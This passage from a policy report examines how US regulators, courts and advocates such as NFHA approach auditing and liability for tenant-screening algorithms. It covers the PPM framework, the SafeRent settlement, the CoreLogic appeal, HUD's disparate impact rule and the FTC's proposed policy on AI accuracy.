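PPM describes what an auditor should examine but does not require vendors to give auditors access. NFHA's proposals from the summer of 2026 would add that requirement. *NFHA's AI Policy Principles* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), dated 13 July, lists Akinwumi first among three contacts, which suggests that he was closely involved but does not show that he wrote all of it. A month later, the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) answered questions from Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, in a comment signed only by the organisation.

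Both documents call for independent third-party audits. The principles would require one before any AI model is used, and would give enforcers access to a company's internal information, including its compliance reviews. The comment urges Congress and regulators to adopt PPM as the basis for such controls. It also says the framework ensures that the selected model is the least discriminatory alternative. That goes further than the 2022 paper, in which the auditor only requests whatever information the developer has.

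As a reason to make audits compulsory, NFHA cites a 2026 study in which Emily Black and colleagues attribute much of the effective fair lending work at financial firms to pressure from federal regulators. If banks needed that pressure, screening vendors with no comparable supervisor are unlikely to adopt PPM voluntarily. But large vendors could afford compulsory audits more easily than small ones, and in another of its principles NFHA asks lawmakers to avoid insurmountable barriers for small firms. The cheaper search that Akinwumi and his co-authors proposed would reduce the cost of audits but not eliminate it.

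The comment bases its discussion of explanations on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to accurately state their main reasons for turning someone down. NFHA wants similar duties for housing AI systems that the Act does not cover. A refused tenant might then learn that a 2019 eviction case lowered their score, and could reply that the court dismissed it. NFHA also suggests a list of the variables a system considers, either public or open to regulators. The list would show whether a vendor counts dismissed cases, but not how much weight it gives them.

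Results cannot replace this information. Samad and colleagues describe an experiment in which two credit models made identical predictions for everyone in the data, although gender influenced one and the other relied on income and tax history. Someone who saw only the decisions could not have told the models apart.

The principles would make developers, vendors and users answerable under civil rights law, according to their roles. For this purpose, NFHA wants accessible records of a company's training data and of how the company built and monitors its system. These records would help a court decide whether an unfair refusal came from the vendor's model or from a cut-off the landlord chose.

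Consumers could also decline automated processing and ask for a human decision, without being refused service or paying more. This would help someone whose file contains a stranger's criminal record, if the reviewer took the time to check it. It would do less for an applicant whose own eviction case was dismissed, because landlords in So's experiment who read the details treated dismissed cases much like judgments.

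### Replacing the records

Housing advocates also want to change the records that go into the score. As datawumi, Akinwumi relayed two of their remedies, positive-only rent reporting and cash-flow underwriting, but gave no evidence on whether they would narrow racial gaps. Positive-only reporting would help only tenants whose landlords or another service reported their payments, and a landlord might come to treat an empty rent history as a bad sign. Bank data would show whether someone has paid rent regularly, which is closer to what a landlord wants to know than an old card debt. It would also show where people shop and who sends them money, and some of those details could become new proxies for race or religion, so a cash-flow score would need the same audit as the scores it replaced.

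Cash-flow screening also depends on access to bank records, and the federal rule that would guarantee that access is not in force. The CFPB completed the rule in October 2024 under Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It required banks to share a customer's data, free of charge, with companies the customer had authorised. Banks sued, and after the change of administration the CFPB agreed with them that the rule was unlawful. In October 2025 the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky blocked enforcement. It concluded in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the law probably gives access only to consumers and to representatives who owe them a loyalty similar to a trustee's, not to commercial third parties. A screening vendor would be an especially poor fit for that representative role because its customer is the landlord.

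In April 2026, the month originally set for the first deadline, Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) described a rule that existed "on paper, but not in practice". By early August the CFPB had sent a replacement proposal to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026). The text was not yet public. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the agency had considered letting banks charge for data after a certain number of free requests. On 14 August, Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either banks or financial technology firms to sue over the fees. Fees would matter to renters, who often pay for their own screening. Applicants could still download their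 bank statements and give them to a landlord, who would have to trust that they were genuine.

### Obstacles to an audit

Even a willing auditor would often lack a basic fact, each applicant's race. PPM refers repeatedly to "available protected class data" but does not say what to do when there is none. Akinwumi and his co-authors could study mortgages because lenders must report applicants' race to the government. Tenant screening has no comparable public dataset.

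Investigators commonly estimate race by combining surnames and addresses with census data, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Errors in these estimates affect the audit's result. Suppose two groups of equal size have true acceptance rates of 90 and 80 percent, and the method assigns a random fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates would be 88 and 82 percent, and the acceptance ratio would rise from 0.89 to 0.93, making the tool look fairer than it is. Real errors are not random, because they depend partly on where people live, and they could exaggerate a gap as well as hide it. An auditor can still use the estimates but should report a range rather than a single figure.

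Secrecy also makes auditing difficult. The vendors' trade association says scoring methods are usually proprietary. This is a fair objection to publishing a model's code but a weak one to an audit, since an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. Legal compulsion does not always overcome this secrecy. Chien and colleagues found that companies under investigation often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because they kept poor records. Testing the software from outside is also hard. Researchers can test hiring by sending employers invented CVs, but an invented tenant has no court or credit file for screening software to find.

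PPM also lists what to measure without setting a limit on how large a gap is acceptable. Employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, though they warn that this rule of thumb does not suit every case. The rule against eviction filings in the earlier example would pass that test, so a universal threshold could excuse some bad tools. Without any threshold, however, two auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same score, and a vendor could advertise that it had undergone a PPM audit regardless of the result. The parties could avoid the worst of these problems by agreeing on a limit at the Purpose stage, before anyone sees the results.

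NFHA itself calls PPM the "gold standard." In the headline of the 2022 press release, it announced that the framework "establishes" that standard, but in the text Rice only hoped that it would become one. The August 2026 comment ends with a long list of NFHA's work on AI, including the framework, research papers and a settlement with a tenant-screening software company. The list includes no completed PPM audit of a screening vendor and no example of a vendor that changed its score because of the framework. Akinwumi's prediction that the framework would drastically limit harm is therefore based on its design.

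## What regulators and courts can require of screening vendors

A screening vendor doesn't decide who gets a flat, and how much this protects the vendor depends on which law an applicant uses. The Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates how the vendor compiles and discloses files, so it applies whoever makes the final decision. Under the Fair Housing Act, an applicant has to show that the vendor itself made housing unavailable, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court made that hard to prove.

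### Accuracy

In February 2023, the FTC and CFPB jointly asked the public how criminal records, eviction records and algorithms affect rental decisions. The FTC (2023) invited tenants, landlords and screening companies to respond by 30 May. NCRC, Upturn and the vendors' trade association responded, but it is unclear whether NFHA did. Akinwumi wants to audit vendors' scores and predictions, whereas Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* urged HUD to declare that vendors violate the Fair Housing Act by supplying them at all, because they prevent landlords from judging each applicant on the facts.

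In October 2023 the two agencies took action against TransUnion's rental-screening business. They alleged that it had reported sealed eviction cases, listed single cases several times, omitted or misstated case outcomes, and failed to tell applicants which companies supplied the records. TransUnion agreed to change its procedures and to pay $11 million to renters and a $4 million civil penalty. The agencies didn't need to prove that a landlord had refused anyone because of a particular error.

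The Fair Credit Reporting Act still lets vendors report a lot of information that landlords could misuse, including convictions of any age and criminal charges up to seven years old that never led to a conviction.

### HUD's guidance on screening

HUD addressed its April 2024 guidance to screening companies as well as landlords. It advised them to ignore arrests that did not lead to a conviction and, as in its 2016 guidance, to assess convictions individually. It also advised against relying on eviction cases that the tenant won or a court dismissed, and questioned the use of credit history for applicants whose vouchers would cover most of the rent. HUD recommended testing AI models for discriminatory effects and searching for less discriminatory alternatives, much as PPM does.

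The administration first removed the guidance, which was never binding, from the website. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), written for landlords, reports that HUD then revoked guidance documents it considered inconsistent with the text of the Fair Housing Act. The Act has not changed, but vendors have lost an official explanation of how to comply with it.

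The association also says that a letter of 25 November 2025 from HUD Secretary Scott Turner to public housing authorities and owners substantially changed the rules on criminal screening for their housing. The letter doesn't set criteria for the ordinary private rental market.

### The SafeRent settlement

*A Home for Digital Equity* treats the lawsuits against SafeRent and CoreLogic as the leading examples of disparate impact claims over screening software. In the SafeRent case, Mary Louis and the other plaintiffs argued that the company's score relied too heavily on credit history and ignored housing vouchers, disproportionately harming Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent argued that it was not responsible because landlords made the decisions.

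In January 2023 the Justice Department and HUD filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view of the law in a lawsuit between other parties. They argued that the Fair Housing Act covers screening companies even when a landlord has the final say. That July a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed the lawsuit's main claims under the Act to proceed.

SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting fault. It also accepted five-year limits on giving landlords scores or accept/decline recommendations for voucher holders. Before introducing a new score for voucher holders, it would have to get the score validated by an outside organisation acceptable to the plaintiffs.

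This validation requirement is close to what Akinwumi and NFHA want from an audit, and a court can enforce it, but it binds only one company for a limited time. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether SafeRent's score was discriminatory, and no appeals court considered whether SafeRent could be liable for a landlord's refusal to rent.

### The CoreLogic ruling

Carmen Arroyo's lawsuit against CoreLogic reached an appeals court. In 2016 she asked to move to a larger flat in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury in an accident, could live with her. The building's manager, WinnResidential, screened him with CoreLogic's CrimSAFE software, which reported "Record(s) Found", and refused him. Arroyo learned only in December, about eight months later, that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania.

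The authorities there eventually dropped the charge. In June 2017, after Arroyo filed a discrimination complaint with the state, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. Arroyo then sued CoreLogic, arguing that its criminal screening had a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center joined the suit and made the same argument on behalf of Black applicants. CoreLogic won on the Fair Housing Act claims after a ten-day trial.

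In *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026), the Second Circuit upheld that result but rejected the trial judge's view that the Act did not cover CoreLogic. It held that the Act excludes no class of defendant, because it forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" housing on a prohibited ground. The court noted that a bank, a municipality or an estate agent can also be liable. It also rejected the argument that the Act does not cover criminal screening. In 1988 Congress exempted refusals based on convictions for making or distributing drugs, which would have been pointless if the Act never applied to refusals based on criminal records.

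Arroyo lost on causation. HUD's disparate impact rule has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that interest.

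In the earlier invented example, group B's higher refusal rate would be the plaintiff's evidence at step one, and the rule that counted only judgments would be the proposal at step three.

Arroyo failed at step one. The Supreme Court requires a "direct relation" between the defendant's conduct and the harm, and foreseeable harm isn't enough. The Second Circuit applies this by asking whether the harm came at the first step after the defendant's conduct. Here, WinnResidential made several decisions in between. It chose which offences counted and how many years to look back, hid the details from its on-site staff, and decided whether to accept Mikhail. In its default message, CoreLogic told the staff to verify that the records applied to the applicant.

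Arroyo argued that CoreLogic could have prevented discriminatory policies by removing old records and charges without convictions from its software. The judges replied that federal law allows vendors to report such charges for seven years, and that making vendors withhold lawful information would extend liability too far. Arroyo also relied on the "cat's paw" theory, under which someone can be liable for a decision formally made by another person who merely passed on their bias. The judges found that WinnResidential had applied its own policy rather than merely passing on CoreLogic's.

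WinnResidential had told the state that it did not know "the facts behind the criminal background findings" because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. A landlord can control all the settings and still give an individual case very little thought. The court, in effect, holds the landlord responsible for this, which is reasonable when the landlord wrote the criteria but much less so when the vendor did.

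### Who can sue, and who can see the file

The ruling also makes it harder for organisations to bring these cases. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center had spent money investigating CoreLogic, helping applicants and revising its training materials. Following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, the Second Circuit held that an organisation cannot gain standing, the right to bring a case, by spending money to oppose a practice. The judges said a 1982 case was different because a property owner's false information had directly interfered with an organisation's housing counselling.

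Organisations can still support individual plaintiffs, but finding them is difficult when so few applicants can name the company that screened them. A single applicant may also be able to challenge less of a vendor's conduct. The Arroyos are not Black, so the claim about Black applicants ended when the centre lost standing.

The judges also ruled against Arroyo on access to her son's file. CoreLogic had first demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail could not legally grant because of his injury. Arroyo was his court-appointed conservator, but her copy of the certificate lacked the visible seal it needed to be valid. The trial judge had awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, finding that CoreLogic had made a proper request impossible for several months.

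The Second Circuit reversed the award. An applicant has a right to the file only after providing proper identification, and Arroyo had not sent a valid certificate even after CoreLogic explained what was missing. The court accepted that seeing the file earlier would have let her get the charge dismissed sooner, but she could not show that correct instructions would have gotten her the file.

### What remains of vendor liability

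NFHA and four other fair housing groups filed a friend-of-the-court brief in the appeal. The outcome supports NFHA's view that the Fair Housing Act covers vendors, but it falls well short of NFHA's July 2026 principles, which demand that developers, vendors and users all be held responsible for their roles. In the Second Circuit (Connecticut, New York and Vermont), a vendor is liable for disparate impact only if its own conduct directly causes the refusal.

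A vendor such as SafeRent may be more exposed to liability than CoreLogic. CoreLogic's CrimSAFE filtered records by criteria the landlord chose, whereas SafeRent designed a score and decided how much weight to give credit history. Louis's landlord also told her it could not override the result. If a vendor sets the criteria and the landlord follows them, a plaintiff has a stronger argument that the landlord merely passed on the vendor's decision. The vendor could still reply that the landlord chose to buy the score and to forbid exceptions.

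The Second Circuit treats causation as a question of fact and overturns a trial judge's finding only for clear error, so a plaintiff who presents better evidence of a vendor's control at trial might win. TechEquity's landlord surveys make such control plausible, but they don't prove that any particular landlord gave up its own judgment.

The ruling also gives vendors an incentive to offer landlords more settings and add a message that landlords should make their own decisions. This could improve screening if landlords used the settings thoughtfully. But landlords could also keep using the same default score while the vendor becomes harder to sue.

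### HUD's plan to remove its disparate impact rule

HUD (2026) proposed in January to delete the three-step rule and leave disparate impact to the courts. It was carrying out an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. HUD argued that the rule no longer reflects current case law and that courts need not defer to the department's reading of the Act after the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*. It also objected that its disparate impact rules presume discrimination whenever groups have different outcomes.

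That last objection is hard to reconcile with the three steps. A difference in outcomes is not enough to establish liability under the rule, because the plaintiff must prove that the defendant's practice caused it, and the defendant can then justify the practice. Arroyo lost at step one under this rule.

The argument about deference is stronger. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, and a HUD regulation can't create or abolish them. HUD says deleting its regulation would therefore not change anyone's rights, and gave the public 30 days to comment instead of its usual 60.

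The main effect would probably be on consistency across circuits and HUD's own enforcement. The Second Circuit has already adopted the three-step test, but the Fifth Circuit reads the 2015 decision as more demanding than HUD's regulation. Without a federal rule, a vendor selling nationwide would have to rely on each circuit's decisions.

According to NFHA's *174 National, State, and Local Organizations Demand HUD Preserves Key Rule* (2026), HUD has also told its staff and the organisations it funds not to pursue disparate impact cases. NFHA led a coalition that asked HUD to reverse those instructions, keep the rule and allow an adequate comment period. Its press release, which doesn't mention Akinwumi, listed "exclusionary tenant screening and biased algorithms" among the barriers that disparate impact law can remove. In the release, NFHA's executive vice president, Nikitra Bailey, said the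 rule provided "much-needed clarity".

In August, HUD (2026) issued a supplementary notice to the proposal and reopened comments for 60 days. It does not appear to have issued a final rule since. In the notice, HUD also proposed removing disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and said it would consider new comments only on that change. Title VI applies to recipients of federal money, such as public housing authorities. The Supreme Court has read it as banning only intentional discrimination, so HUD has a stronger legal basis for that change than for the one under the Fair Housing Act.

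In the notice, HUD also made the government's most serious constitutional argument, which is that an organisation has to measure outcomes by race to avoid liability for unequal ones, and may then feel pressure to treat people differently by race to make the outcomes more equal. Anyone searching for a less discriminatory screening model faces a version of this problem, since the search requires data or estimates about race.

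But measuring a gap is different from using race to judge an applicant. In the invented example, a vendor could notice the gap between groups A and B and stop counting dismissed cases for any applicant. HUD's concern applies more strongly to a model that uses race as an input, or to a vendor that adjusts scores until groups have equal acceptance rates. The three-step rule requires neither, but a vendor worried about lawsuits might still do one of them, which would expose it to a disparate treatment claim.

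### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it called the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. The FTC argued that a company deceives consumers if its system pursues undisclosed objectives that they don't expect. According to a comment by NFHA (2026), co-signed by the Center for Responsible Lending, those objectives could include compliance with state anti-discrimination laws. The FTC also argued that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with its position, and focused mainly on Colorado's.

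In the FTC's proposal, "accuracy" concerns whether a company has steered its system's output away from what users expect, whereas in the Fair Credit Reporting Act it concerns whether a vendor has correctly reported an applicant's records.

Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agreed with the FTC that consumers deserve to know when an AI system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect, but thought that parts of the proposal departed from the agency's established approach. The concern is also fair in tenant screening, where a landlord who buys a prediction of who will pay the rent could reasonably object if the vendor secretly altered the scores for another purpose. The case for deception is much weaker if the vendor discloses the change, or replaces the model with a less discriminatory one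 that predicts equally well.

NFHA challenged the FTC's evidence about what consumers expect. The FTC had relied on a finding that, more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI output without checking it. That figure came from one week of conversations with a single AI system, and the researchers had warned that people might check the answers elsewhere. NFHA cited a poll in which 75 percent of adults wanted companies to prove that AI used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing doesn't discriminate. The poll came from the Leadership Conference, which campaigns for laws requiring this. It also measured what people want companies to do, which isn't quite the same as what they expect AI to do already.

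NFHA's legal argument is stronger than its polling. Under conflict preemption, federal law overrides a state law only if a company cannot obey both or if the state law obstructs the purposes of Congress. NFHA cited court decisions that let state consumer protection laws operate alongside the FTC Act, and 2004 federal guidance that treated the Act and fair housing laws as compatible. A vendor can usually obey both by testing its score for discrimination and telling landlords it does so.

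The FTC's ordinary power to act against deceptive claims could also help renters. NFHA noted that the agency had acted against companies that overstated what their AI could do, including the makers of a facial recognition system and a tool for detecting AI-written text. The same principle would apply to a screening vendor that advertised its score as accurate or unbiased without evidence.

### State law

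Some states directly restrict the use of particular records. Since 2019, New York has barred landlords from refusing applicants because of past or pending eviction cases, and New Jersey generally bars landlords from checking criminal history before making a conditional offer. Applicants don't have to prove a disparate impact under rules like these, but the rules mostly bind landlords and don't require anyone to audit a vendor's model.

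Broader state laws are less certain to help. In the CoreLogic case, Arroyo also sued under Connecticut's law on unfair trade practices, and the trial judge rejected her claim about the criminal screening for the same reasons as her federal claim.

State officials have nevertheless tried to fill some of the gap left by federal agencies. NFHA (2026) welcomed guidance that 14 state attorneys general issued on 17 September 2026, affirming that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, including in housing. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the University of Michigan surveyed 480 state AI bills from the 2024 sessions, a sign of legislators' interest but not a measure of how well renters are protected. Writing as datawumi after NFHA's 2026 conference, Akinwumi concluded that setting guardrails now "falls to local advocates, municipal planners, and state coalitions".

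In its 2026 Trends Report, published in October with Akinwumi among the ten authors, the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) still calls for protection at the national level. Its policy recommendations include one to "Protect Civil Rights in Housing-Related AI and Automated Systems" and another to fully fund local fair housing enforcement. The two are connected because private non-profit groups handle most housing discrimination complaints in the United States. Together with the Justice Department, they processed 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before. NFHA warns against reading the drop as a fall in discrimination, since the administration's attempts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services.
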